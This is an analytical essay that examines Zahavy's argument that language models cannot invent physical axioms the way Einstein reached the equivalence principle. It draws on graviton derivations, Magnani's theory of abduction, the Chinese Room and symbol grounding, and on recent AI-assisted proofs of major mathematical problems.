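Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle have found the error about static fields by "systematically optimizing over subsets of axioms". Seven assumptions have only 128 subsets, but searching them would not have repaired the 1913 theory, because the mistake is not among the seven. The last assumption, that the theory must agree with Newton's, is correct, but Einstein wrongly thought this agreement required space around the Sun to be flat. A search could remove that belief only if someone had first listed it as a separate assumption.

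Formal proof could help by exposing hidden assumptions. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof. Grossmann's claim that his tensor did not agree with Newton's theory would have failed this check unless he had stated the assumption of flat space. Once that assumption was stated, a search could have tried removing it.

Zahavy says the 1913 derivation failed because "the axioms were incorrect", and that an AI could find and remove incorrect axioms. He concedes more here than he seems to intend, because such an AI would be revising the assumptions of physics as well as deriving results from them. Removing a false assumption is still easier than thinking of a new one, but both are part of building a theory.

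### What the proofs of 2026 add

When Zahavy wrote in January, his best examples of machine deduction were medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and Aristotle, a system that had produced verified solutions to some open research questions. AI has since settled much harder problems.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof took 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line"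 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown before that it was mathematically well defined. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, whether the theory's particles have a minimum mass, was still open in late November.

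The Yang–Mills proof is closer to physics than the Riemann proof, but it did not require new axioms about nature. The prize problem specifies the properties the theory must have, and OpenAI's system had to show that a theory with those properties exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

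Of the three results, the strongest evidence of new ideas comes from May, when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 科技日报 quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, who called this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions and did not simply search by brute force. But he said it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he did not think it comparable to Einstein's breakthrough. Mullainathan is a computer scientist, not a mathematician, so this is an informed outsider's opinion.

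A proof of a stated conjecture, however difficult, cannot show that an AI can invent axioms. If Claude had added an axiom of its own, it would have proved a different statement from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof can, however, introduce new concepts through any number of definitions. Lean checks only that the steps follow, not whether a definition will be useful elsewhere. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* argues that deduction alone does not explain where new mathematical content comes from, and neither does induction or abduction.

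According to 爱范儿, the mathematician Terence Tao asked the audience of his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians to suppose that AI would soon do much of research-level mathematics at an affordable cost, with some human supervision. He then asked what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Besides solving problems, he said, they build theories, try to understand the world and train the next generation. He worried that proofs could soon pile up faster than people can check and explain them. If Tao is right, a count of solved conjectures leaves out part of mathematics, including the theory-building that most resembles Einstein's work.

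Zahavy raises a similar difficulty, which he calls a problem of intent. A theorem prover starts with a conjecture, but Einstein was trying to build a theory that described reality, and nobody had given him a statement to prove. The 2026 results do not remove this difficulty, because people had posed all three problems beforehand.

### The equivalence principle as a theorem

Zahavy argues that deduction can't be the source of the axioms because axioms are premises. But whether a statement is an axiom depends on which statements one chooses to start from. In Euclid's geometry, one can assume the parallel postulate and prove Pythagoras's theorem, or do the reverse. The fourth assumption on Zahavy's own list, that gravitational energy is a source of gravity, is another example, since he says that Einstein *deduced* it from *E* = *mc*² and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

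The equivalence principle can also be derived as a theorem. Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and Stanley Deser each derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and a hypothetical particle, the graviton, which would carry gravity as the photon carries electromagnetism. Feynman gave his version in lectures in 1962 and 1963, Weinberg published his in 1964 and 1965, and Deser in 1970. Their combined argument runs as follows.

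1. *Choose the particle.* A force carried by a particle with mass dies away quickly with distance. Gravity reaches across the solar system, so the graviton has no mass. Its spin, a quantum property that determines how its field changes under rotation, must be even, because odd spin would make masses repel each other as like electric charges do. Spin 0 leads to theories like Nordström's, in which Mercury's perihelion moves the wrong way. The next possibility is spin 2, and Weinberg showed that massless particles of higher spin cannot produce a long-range force.

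2. *Write the simplest equation.* The field of a spin-2 particle is a symmetric table, *h*ᵢₖ, with ten entries. A massless particle has only two independent states, so most of the ten must be redundant. They are redundant if adding ∂ᵢξₖ + ∂ₖξᵢ to the table, for any four functions ξ, makes no physical difference. This requirement fixes the simplest equation for the field, apart from a constant, and it is the weak-field form of Einstein's.

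3. *Find how strongly matter responds.* Weinberg considered a collision that gives off a graviton of very low energy. Let *p* be the energy and momentum of each particle and *f* the strength with which it responds to gravity. The redundancy in step 2 requires the total of *f* × *p* to be the same before and after the collision. Conservation of energy and momentum already requires this of the total of *p*. Both can hold in every collision only if *f* is the same for all particles, so gravitational mass equals inertial mass.

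4. *Include gravity's own energy.* The equation in step 2 is consistent only if its source conserves energy and momentum. Matter alone does not, because it exchanges energy with the gravitational field, so the field's energy must be part of the source. Adding it changes the equation, which changes the field's energy, which requires another correction, and so on. Without any corrections, the theory gives Mercury about 57 arcseconds a century. The first correction brings this down to 43.

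5. *Add up the corrections.* Deser rewrote the theory so that the series ended after a single step, and the result was Einstein's field equations. Rulers and clocks respond to a metric that combines flat spacetime with the graviton field, so nobody can detect the flat spacetime on which the derivation began.

Most of the assumptions in Zahavy's list become consequences.

| Assumption in Zahavy's list | Place in the spin-2 derivation |
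|---|---|
| Same laws for accelerating observers | Follows once the redundancy in step 2 extends to the full theory |
| Equivalence principle | Follows from steps 3 and 5 |
| Free fall along geodesics | Follows from the conservation of energy and momentum |
| Gravitational energy as a source | Follows from step 4 |
| Stress-energy tensor as the source | Follows from steps 2 and 3 |
| Generalised Poisson equation | Is the final result |
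| Agreement with Newton | Partly assumed, in choosing the particle and the strength of gravity |

The AI researcher Yong Zheng-Xin used this derivation against Zahavy in an August 2026 blog post, *Hot take: LLM can "jump"*. In Balani and Panda's summary, Yong argues that Feynman's route reaches the same equations as Einstein's, largely by deduction. If LLMs are mastering deduction, as Zahavy says, they could follow Feynman's route without imagining an elevator or the sensation of falling. This challenges the idea that *any* reasoner must reach the equivalence principle through simulated experience, though Einstein may still have done so.

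### How much does the derivation assume?

The physicist Thanu Padmanabhan argued in *From Gravitons to Gravity* (2008) that the derivation is less automatic than textbooks suggest. One of his objections is that the standard action for general relativity, the quantity from which physicists derive the field equations, includes a term that no series of corrections to the simple graviton theory can produce. This term does not affect the field equations, so the objection does not weaken Zheng-Xin's point.

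Padmanabhan's objection to step 4 is more serious. A field's energy can be defined in several ways that all respect conservation. When Padmanabhan coupled the graviton to its energy as physicists conventionally define it, he did not get Einstein's theory. To get it, he had to use a different quantity, which he found by working backwards from general relativity. The instruction to "include gravity's own energy" therefore requires choosing a definition, and it is easier to choose correctly if one knows the answer. Deser defended his derivation in 2010 and said critics had misunderstood it. Nicolas Boulanger and colleagues had shown in 2001 that one can avoid defining the energy at all. They required the redundancy in step 2 to remain in some form after every correction and allowed no more than two derivatives, and this led to Einstein's theory, with or without a cosmological constant.

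Another objection is that Zheng-Xin's example relies on physics developed after 1907. Zahavy asks what an AI could have done with the knowledge available to Einstein, who had no quantum field theory at the time. Physicists introduced spin only in 1925, and Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down the equation for a free spin-2 particle in 1939. The example therefore does not show that an AI could have found general relativity in 1907.

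Steps 2, 4 and 5 don't need quantum theory, though. They also work for an ordinary field in special relativity, and many of the materials were available by 1913. The physicist Max von Laue had described the stress-energy tensor, and Nordström had worked out a theory in which the gravitational field was a single number at each point. A field with four components, like the electromagnetic one, would have made masses repel. A system that went through the possibilities in order of complexity might then have tried a symmetric table with ten entries. This is speculation, and Feynman, Weinberg and Deser had the great advantage of knowing which equations they were looking for.

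Zahavy could also reply that the derivation starts from other axioms. Somebody had to invent special relativity and quantum theory, and every deduction needs premises. This is correct, but it shows only that a jump is needed somewhere, not that the equivalence principle had to come from one. That principle is his main example of an axiom that only simulated experience could supply.

### Deriving, choosing and inventing

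Zahavy concedes that language models can deduce. Deduction means working out what follows from fixed axioms, and it includes work as varied as calculating Mercury's orbit from *R*ᵢₖ = 0 and proving the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems now do this at the highest level in mathematics and are catching up in physics. Kagan-Kans reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished research problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day.

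Choosing among axioms also takes judgement. In 1907, physicists could adjust Newton's law to special relativity in many ways, and Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski saw no great difficulty in doing so. Norton explains that Einstein found a flaw in the simplest of these theories, in which a body moving sideways would fall slightly less far than one dropped from rest. The difference was too small to measure, and other physicists knew of it but ignored it. Einstein could deduce the effect, but not that it was a reason to reject the theories. Balani and Panda point out that a deductive search can find anomalies without showing which of them justify giving up a rule.

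LLMs can make some choices like this when someone else sets the constraints. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* reports a test of whether fourteen models would abandon their default answers when the stated constraints ruled them out, using 259 problems with certified answers. Several models did so and answered correctly. But the problems supplied the constraints, while Einstein had to decide for himself that all bodies must fall exactly alike.

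Inventing an axiom means proposing one that was not already among the candidates. Zahavy makes this look rarer than it is when he says that proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations is "fundamentally a deduction". Those equations describe electricity and magnetism, and nothing about gravity follows from them. Someone who copies their form is proposing a hypothesis by analogy, and has to change the equations so that masses attract. If LLMs can do this, they already have a modest ability to invent. The graviton also came from such an analogy, after physicists had learned from electromagnetism to treat a force as an exchange of particles.

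## What mechanism does the paper say produced the new axioms?

Zahavy argues that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by what Magnani calls manipulative abduction. Zahavy divides the thought experiment into two stages. Einstein first simulated a physical situation in his mind, which gave him an imagined observation, and then inferred the best explanation of it. On this account, the simulation takes the place of the missing data, and the explanation becomes the axiom.

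### Thinking through doing

Magnani sorts abductions partly by where the reasoning happens. In theoretical abduction it happens internally, through either words and logic or inner models such as mental pictures. In manipulative abduction the reasoner handles something in the outside world and gets information that thinking alone would not have provided. *Thinking through Doing* (Magnani, 2001) takes an example from Galileo, whose anatomist learns from a cadaver what Aristotle's followers could not find in their "world of paper". *Epistemic Mediators and Manipulative Abduction in Model-Based Reasoning* (Magnani, 2003) applies the idea to the diagrams that helped mathematicians discover non-Euclidean geometry.

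By this classification, Einstein's elevator is a theoretical abduction that uses a mental model, since he only imagined the elevator and handled nothing. Magnani (2009) also ties manipulative abduction to "concrete manipulations of external objects" in *Abductive Cognition*, the book Zahavy cites, and Dellantonio and Pastore (2025) stress the same feature in *Crafting Knowledge Through Manipulating the Environment*. But Magnani also connects the term with embodied and unexpressed knowledge, which probably attracted Zahavy to it.

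The distinction matters because a cadaver can contain things the anatomist has never thought of, while an imagined elevator contains only what the person imagining it already knows and whatever follows from that. Imagination can still bring out knowledge that someone has never put into words, such as how the stomach feels when an elevator starts to drop. Zahavy's account depends on this kind of knowledge, since he has ruled out both new observations and deduction.

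### From the roof to the elevator

Einstein's first attempts to fit gravity into special relativity clashed with Galileo's law that all bodies fall at the same rate. Weinstein (2012) recounts in *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* that Einstein began to suspect this law was the key to the problem. He then imagined someone falling from the roof of a house. Anything the person drops, whatever its material, falls at the same rate and stays alongside. As far as the person can tell, there is no gravity nearby, so Einstein concluded that a falling observer may claim to be at rest.

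The elevator scene is the reverse, with acceleration imitating gravity where there is none. Suppose a physicist stands in a sealed cabin far from any star or planet, and a cable pulls the cabin upwards with an acceleration *g* of 9.8 m/s². To accelerate a 70 kg physicist at this rate, the floor has to push with about 690 newtons, the same force a floor on Earth would exert.

The physicist now releases a lead ball and a wooden ball from a height *h* of 1.5 metres. Nothing pushes the balls any more, so both continue at the speed they had at release, while the floor keeps gaining speed and catches up with them after

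*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) ≈ 0.55 seconds.

Neither ball's mass appears in this formula, because no force acts on either ball. The physicist, who is moving with the cabin, sees both balls fall and land together.

If the same cabin stands on Earth, gravity pulls on the balls, and they land together only because inertial and gravitational mass are equal. The physicist feels the same weight and sees the same fall as before, so cannot tell the two situations apart by dropping things.

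Einstein inferred that gravity and acceleration are one phenomenon. In the accelerating cabin, all bodies must fall alike because the floor is moving up to meet them. If gravity is the same thing, all bodies must fall alike on Earth too, and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is no longer a coincidence.

Acceleration matches gravity exactly only in a very small region. On Earth, balls released at opposite walls of a 3-metre cabin both fall towards the planet's centre, so after falling 1.5 metres they are about 0.7 micrometres closer together. In the accelerating cabin they would stay the same distance apart. Norton reports that Arthur Eddington, and later the physicist J. L. Synge, held that a true gravitational field consists of spacetime curvature, which the converging balls reveal. No change in an observer's motion can create or remove curvature, so on their view the accelerating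 cabin contains no gravity. Einstein used the word "gravity" more broadly, and Zahavy follows him in calling the field in the cabin "by definition" genuine. But adopting a broader definition of a word does not amount to discovering that two phenomena are the same.

### Light and clocks

The equivalence principle covers light and clocks as well as falling balls, and this leads to new predictions.

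Suppose a beam of light enters the accelerating cabin horizontally and crosses to the opposite wall, 3 metres away. The crossing takes *t* = 3/(3 × 10⁸) = 10⁻⁸ seconds. In that time the acceleration carries the cabin upwards by an extra

½*gt*² = ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres,

so the beam strikes the far wall that much lower than it came in. The drop is less than a third of the width of a proton. If the two cabins are equivalent, light must drop by the same amount in the cabin on Earth, which means that gravity bends light.

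To get the result for clocks, suppose a clock on the floor sends a light wave to the ceiling, a height *h* above. The wave takes about *h*/*c* to arrive, and by then the ceiling is moving faster than the floor was when the wave left, by *gh*/*c*. A receiver moving away from a source at speed *v* gets fewer wave crests per second, by a fraction *v*/*c*. The ceiling therefore receives the floor clock's signal slowed by the fraction

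*gh*/*c*².

For a height of 3 metres this is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about one second in 100 million years.

In the cabin on Earth, the floor and ceiling are both at rest, so motion cannot explain the missing crests. The crests cannot be piling up on the way either, because nothing in the cabin changes with time, so the floor clock must run slower than the ceiling clock. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka confirmed the effect in 1960 with gamma rays in a tower at Harvard, where a height difference of 22.5 metres produces a shift of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

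### What Newton had already predicted

Zahavy writes that Newton's framework "offered no satisfying explanation" for the observation Einstein imagined. But the calculation for the balls in the accelerating cabin uses only Newton's laws. Newton's *Principia* (1687) also covers the fall from the roof. Its sixth corollary states that if bodies all accelerate equally in the same direction, they move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. Newton's theory lacked only an explanation of why inertial and gravitational mass are equal.

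A Newtonian could therefore have predicted everything Einstein observed in the simulation. Einstein's new contribution was the interpretation, and especially the decision to extend it from falling bodies to all of physics. Bodily sensation gives little support for that extension, because people can feel their own weight but not light dropping by a fraction of a proton's width. Someone with the same sensations could have concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on solid bodies but different effects on light.

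In his published argument of 1907, Einstein compared two coordinate systems, one accelerating and one at rest in a uniform gravitational field, and assumed that they were physically equivalent in every respect. He did not mention sensations. His popular book of 1917 described a passenger in a large chest pulled by a rope. He may have pictured such a scene much earlier, or he may have devised it for teaching. The falling observer is better evidence of how he reached the principle, although it too comes from a later recollection.

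In *Ideas and Methods*, the 1920 manuscript that contains this recollection, Einstein introduced the falling observer by comparing gravity with the electric field that a moving magnet produces. In Zahavy's quotation, an ellipsis replaces this comparison, which goes back to the magnet and coil in Einstein's 1905 paper. An observer moving with the magnet finds no electric field, while an observer at rest beside the coil does, so the field's presence depends on the observer's motion. Einstein proposed that gravity was relative in the same way. Following this analogy with a theory he had already published does not require a feeling of weightlessness. When Zahavy says that Einstein established his premises "solely through internal simulation", he leaves out both the analogy and the experimental law of free fall.

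### The physical prior

Zahavy argues that a "physical prior" let Einstein pick one axiom out of all the possible ones. In statistics, a prior is what a reasoner believes before taking the evidence into account, and it decides between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. In Zahavy's account, Einstein's prior was his memory of how gravity feels. The acceleration he simulated felt the same, so he could drop every hypothesis that treated the two as different, which left far fewer to search.

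Zahavy thinks this happened outside language. He quotes Einstein's remark that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought", from a letter Einstein wrote in the 1940s to Jacques Hadamard, who was asking mathematicians and physicists how they worked. Einstein went on to say that the elements of his thinking were visual and sometimes muscular, and that he had to search for words afterwards. These lines support Zahavy better than the one he quotes, but they were written nearly forty years after 1907, describe Einstein's thinking in general, and do not mention the equivalence principle.

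Zahavy also gives examples of priors that have little to do with sensation, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the central place of the Sun and the "objective anger" that he says drove Marx's analysis of capital. He calls such intuitions "pre-symbolic", but Neoplatonism was a philosophical tradition with a large literature. If a belief like Kepler's can narrow the search, a reasoner could acquire a useful prior from books.

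Zahavy compares Einstein's simulation to test-time reinforcement learning, in which a system facing a hard problem invents variations of it, learns to solve those, and then returns to the original. AlphaProof used this method to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, and Zahavy also cites his own work on a chess position that Penrose made famous. The crucial difference, in his view, is that Einstein's variation required new axioms, while a variation on a chess position still obeys the rules of chess.

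However, the elevator is also a variation within fixed rules. Moving the physicist from Earth into deep space changes the situation, but Newton's laws still determine how the balls fall. The rules change only when Einstein declares that gravity and acceleration are the same. So the comparison fits the simulation better than Zahavy allows, and only the explanation requires a new mechanism.

### How far one principle went

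In 1911, Einstein used the equivalence principle to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight. The calculation in effect adds up the drops in a long row of small cabins along the ray's path. For light that just grazes the Sun, whose mass is *M* and radius *R*, the angle is

2*GM*/(*c*²*R*) ≈ 0.87 arcseconds.

The German astronomer Johann Soldner had published almost the same figure in 1804, using Newton's theory and treating light as a stream of particles. The correct angle is twice as large, about 1.75 arcseconds. The principle covers what happens inside each small cabin but not how neighbouring cabins fit together, so it leaves out the half of the bending that comes from the curvature of space.

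Norton argues in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that the principle guided Einstein well until it led him to a theory that violated the conservation of momentum. When Einstein repaired that theory in 1912, he had to accept that the principle held only in infinitely small regions. His 1913 theory "flatly contradicted" the principle, in Norton's words, but Einstein published the theory anyway.

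Einstein therefore did not treat the principle as a fixed axiom from which everything else had to follow. The principle is also only one of the seven assumptions Zahavy lists. The simulation might explain a second, the extension of relativity to accelerating observers, but it could hardly explain the stress-energy tensor or the agreement with Newton's theory. Even if Zahavy is right about the elevator, he has explained only a small part of how Einstein arrived at his axioms.

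### Where did the hypothesis come from?

Peirce classified inferences by Rule, Case and Result, but he also described abduction with a schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets it out as follows. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. In Einstein's case, C is that all bodies fall alike, and A is the hypothesis that gravity and acceleration are the same.

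The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that this reasoning cannot be the source of A, because A already appears in the second premise. Einstein could not notice that the equivalence principle would explain free fall until he had thought of the principle. The schema describes how he might have justified taking the idea seriously once he had it.

Frankfurt then considered whether abduction might be a way of *adopting* hypotheses for further study instead of inventing them. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for any given fact, and a filter that admits them all would be of little use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that perhaps only a handful of the hypotheses that account for a fact explain it satisfactorily. This reply defends abduction as a way to select hypotheses, but doesn't explain how they are invented.

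Frankfurt's objection is particularly awkward for Zahavy, who defines the explanatory stage as "inference to the best explanation". Modern philosophers use this phrase for judging hypotheses already proposed, while Peirce was concerned with how people come up with them. If Einstein only chose the best candidate in the second stage, he was using the ordinary kind of abduction, which Zahavy now concedes language models can do.

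The Decoder describes the harder kind as inventing a cause with no precedent in language. That identifies the right difficulty, but the equivalence principle is an odd example of it. Physicists in 1907 already had words for gravity, acceleration and both kinds of mass, and anyone could have stated the principle using them. According to Balani and Panda, a critic named Farmer has suggested that the principle may be a case of "identity abduction", in which someone recognises that two separately developed ideas describe the same thing. If so, the principle was a new claim built from familiar concepts.

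In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, part of a 1903 lecture, Peirce considers the view that wholly new conceptions must all come from perception because abduction cannot supply them. This view would fit Zahavy's account, because a simulation could give Einstein the idea as a kind of imagined perception. But Peirce also notes the objection that experience would then have to present the whole of every hypothesis in advance, however fantastic. The physicist in the elevator perceives weight and falling balls, but nothing in that experience presents the claim that clocks on the floor run slow.

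In his abstract, Zahavy calls "the translation of simulation into formal axioms" the critical bottleneck, but he does not explain this step. He describes what Einstein imagined and concluded, and connects the two by saying that the sensations were indistinguishable. A mechanism would also have to explain why Einstein chose this scene out of countless others, and why he extended a similarity between sensations to light and clocks. Magnani's theory does not answer these questions, since Magnani admitted in 2001 that "very little" was known about what governs manipulative abduction.

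Inventing many candidates and scoring them would not be enough either. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* points out that a score can rank existing candidates but does not explain how a new *kind* of candidate arises. Zahavy therefore identifies a gap more than he describes a mechanism. The gap is also narrower than he suggests. Ordinary Newtonian physics is enough to simulate the falling balls, so the unexplained step is how Einstein got from them to a principle about all of physics.

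## Why does the paper hold that language models lack this mechanism?

Zahavy gives two reasons why a language model could not repeat Einstein's thought experiment. The first is that its words have no connection to physical things. It can write about weight but has never felt it, so it has no sense experience from which to leap to new axioms. The second is that it cannot intervene in a simulated world. Einstein could imagine cutting the elevator's cable and picture what would follow, but Zahavy thinks a language model can only make deductions from existing texts.

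Zahavy's phrase "sensory agency" combines sense experience with the ability to test changes, but a system can have one without the other. Someone watching a film connects the word "falling" with the sight of things falling, yet cannot change what happens on the screen. A car maker's crash simulator has no sense experience of cars, but it can work out what happens if the car hits the wall at twice the speed. The difference matters because it is much easier to give an AI a simulator than sense experience.

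### Searle's room

Zahavy compares LLMs to "Chinese Rooms", which handle the language of physics without access to the things it describes. He cites Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) for this, but the Chinese Room comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), as Harnad acknowledges.

Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room while people outside handed him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for which characters to hand back. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the first batch is background knowledge, the second is a story and the third is a set of questions about it, or that he is handing back answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing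 that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Some researchers replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Philosophers have argued about the Chinese room ever since, but Zahavy's case doesn't depend on who is right, because the thought experiment is about understanding and his claim is about what a model can produce. The room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If its program matched a great physicist and someone asked how to improve on Newton, the room would return a great physicist's answer. At most, then, the thought experiment shows that an LLM could not understand the equivalence principle. An LLM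 might still be able to propose it.

Searle's argument also counts against adding a world model. Critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motorized limbs. He replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. A world model would likewise give an AI more numbers to process, so if Searle is right, adding one brings no understanding. His argument therefore can't explain why LLMs lack something that a world model would supply.

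### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad is more useful to Zahavy because he proposes a solution. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Adding all of Chinese literature would not help. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, but they already knew another language and the world it described.

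Harnad's solution starts from the senses. Someone who sees horses forms "iconic representations", which copy the shapes that horses cast on the retina and make it possible to tell one horse from another. Recognising an animal as a horse also requires learning which features separate horses from mules and donkeys. He calls the result a "categorical representation", and he suggested that a neural network could learn it from labelled examples. The name "horse" then refers to something outside language and can help define other words. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can use the description "horse with stripes" to recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

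Harnad's zebra example weakens the claim that a new axiom needs a new simulation. If "gravity" and "acceleration" already have meaning, a reasoner can understand a sentence that equates them without imagining an elevator. The claim that language models lack this mechanism then depends on whether their elementary words have any grounding. A network that learns from captioned photographs does roughly what Harnad proposed for "horse". Grounding "heavy" this way is harder, because a photograph can show a shelf sagging under books but not how it feels to lift them.

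Harnad writes in a footnote that grounding is, strictly, "a problem only for cognitive modeling, not for AI in general". If an ungrounded system does everything its builders want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols have a meaning of their own, though he thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. So the claim that ungrounded models can't find axioms is a prediction about performance, and it needs experimental evidence.

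### Apparent abduction and borrowed meaning

In December 2025, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two groups of colleagues published arguments similar to Zahavy's. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, hold that LLMs produce text that looks like abduction without performing any. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick oil and settle on the battery. A mechanic would give much the same answer by thinking about the battery, but they argue that the model reproduces the way people write about breakdowns. The model also doesn't go on to test the battery and reconsider.

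This goes further than Zahavy, who now concedes that LLMs can choose among known explanations. It also covers fewer systems, because Floridi and colleagues discuss only text-only models that predict the next token. They allow that when a model and a person reach the same hypothesis, the difference in process may matter for its justification but not for its content. This concession is important because whether an AI could have come up with the equivalence principle is a question about content. Physicists could have supplied the justification afterwards.

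Zahavy interprets the evidence too flexibly. When a model outperforms people on a reasoning test, Zahavy suggests that it has seen many similar examples, but when a model fails, Zahavy takes the failure as a sign that it cannot reason. The paper also claims that nothing extraordinary separates successive GPT models apart from scale and broader training data. By the time it was written, however, developers were using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and models could run code and read the results. A model that writes a program, sees it fail and revises its explanation has some of the feedback that Zahavy considers missing. Zahavy anticipates this objection and argues that such additions only prove that the model alone lacks this feedback. That may be true, but it matters little to whether an AI system can do science.

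Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, ask how a model's words can mean anything at all. Suppose someone wants to know the colour of snow. An ideal reader of reliable texts could draw a certain set of statements from them, *P*_human. A person who consults an LLM draws a set of statements from its answer, *P*_AI. The answer is sound if

*P*_AI ⊆ *P*_human,

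which means that everything in it is something the ideal reader could also have concluded. Any statement outside that set is a hallucination. People can also go and look at the snow, which has no counterpart on the model's side. The model's words are about snow only because the people who wrote its training text had seen some. Floridi and colleagues conclude that LLMs do not solve the grounding problem but get round it by borrowing meaning from people.

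This plausibly explains how a model can be right about snow, but the definition gives strange results for a new axiom. If an ideal reader in 1907 could have drawn the equivalence principle from the physics of the day, a model could have stated it soundly without any contact with the world. Otherwise, the principle counts as a hallucination, however well later experiments support it. Floridi and colleagues accept that a hallucination can be true. Their standard suits a model used to pass on what people know, but it would count a machine's best new idea as an error.

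### Evidence that has aged quickly

Zahavy asks how transformers could invent new physics when they struggle to work out the rules of arithmetic, and cites two papers that he dates to 2024. In one, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo had two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, multiply numbers without showing their working. The models often got the first digit right but the last digit wrong, even though the last is easier to calculate. In 47 × 83 = 3,901, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 3 = 21, while the first depends on the size of both numbers.

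The other paper, *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, supports nearly the opposite of his point. Yang and colleagues trained a model with two billion weights to do arithmetic on long numbers with almost 100% accuracy. GPT-4, which was far larger but had no such training, got only 4.3% of the multiplications right. Transformers can therefore learn arithmetic from enough examples. Current models can also calculate by running a line of code, so slips in mental arithmetic are weak evidence of whether they could do physics.

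Zahavy also relies on the views of two researchers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed in a 2022 paper that agents use a world model to predict the consequences of their actions before choosing one. An article in the Chinese magazine 世界科学 (2026) quotes him as saying he cannot imagine a true agent without that ability. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wrote in November 2025 that even models that handle images rarely did better than chance at judging distance, orientation and size. Both know the field well, but both have founded companies that build world models. LeCun's paper also describes a design for future systems and does not measure what LLMs can do.

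A 2024 study described in 世界科学 is better evidence that a model can lack a usable picture of the world. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave sensible routes but did badly when they asked for a detour. It had learned how people describe journeys without learning a map it could use to work out what happens when a street closes. However, the model had learned only from directions, so the result may not apply to one that has also seen maps.

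Zahavy's conclusion discusses two systems that automate research. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, gets research ideas from an LLM, writes and runs code to test them, and drafts a paper on the results. Zahavy objects that it only recombines existing concepts to improve its scores. This fairly describes its early papers, which made small changes to known machine-learning methods. But recombination alone cannot be the flaw, because the equivalence principle also combined two concepts that physicists already had.

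AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025, keeps a collection of programs. An LLM proposes changes to them, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required. Zahavy says that AlphaEvolve "relies on a gradient", which Einstein did not have. But it needs only a score, and an evaluator can score anything a program can measure, including how simple a theory is. The difficulty is that somebody has to write the evaluator first. Nobody in 1907 would have written one that favoured the equivalence principle without already suspecting that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass needed an explanation.

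### What current models can see

Current models are still weak at visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, all of which people can solve. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them, even though one correct answer in three attempts counted as solving a question.

This supports Zahavy in one respect, because the models failed to recognize things that people can see. But a model that solves most of the questions is unreliable, whereas Zahavy called models "incapable". The same caution applies to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a January survey that found that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios.

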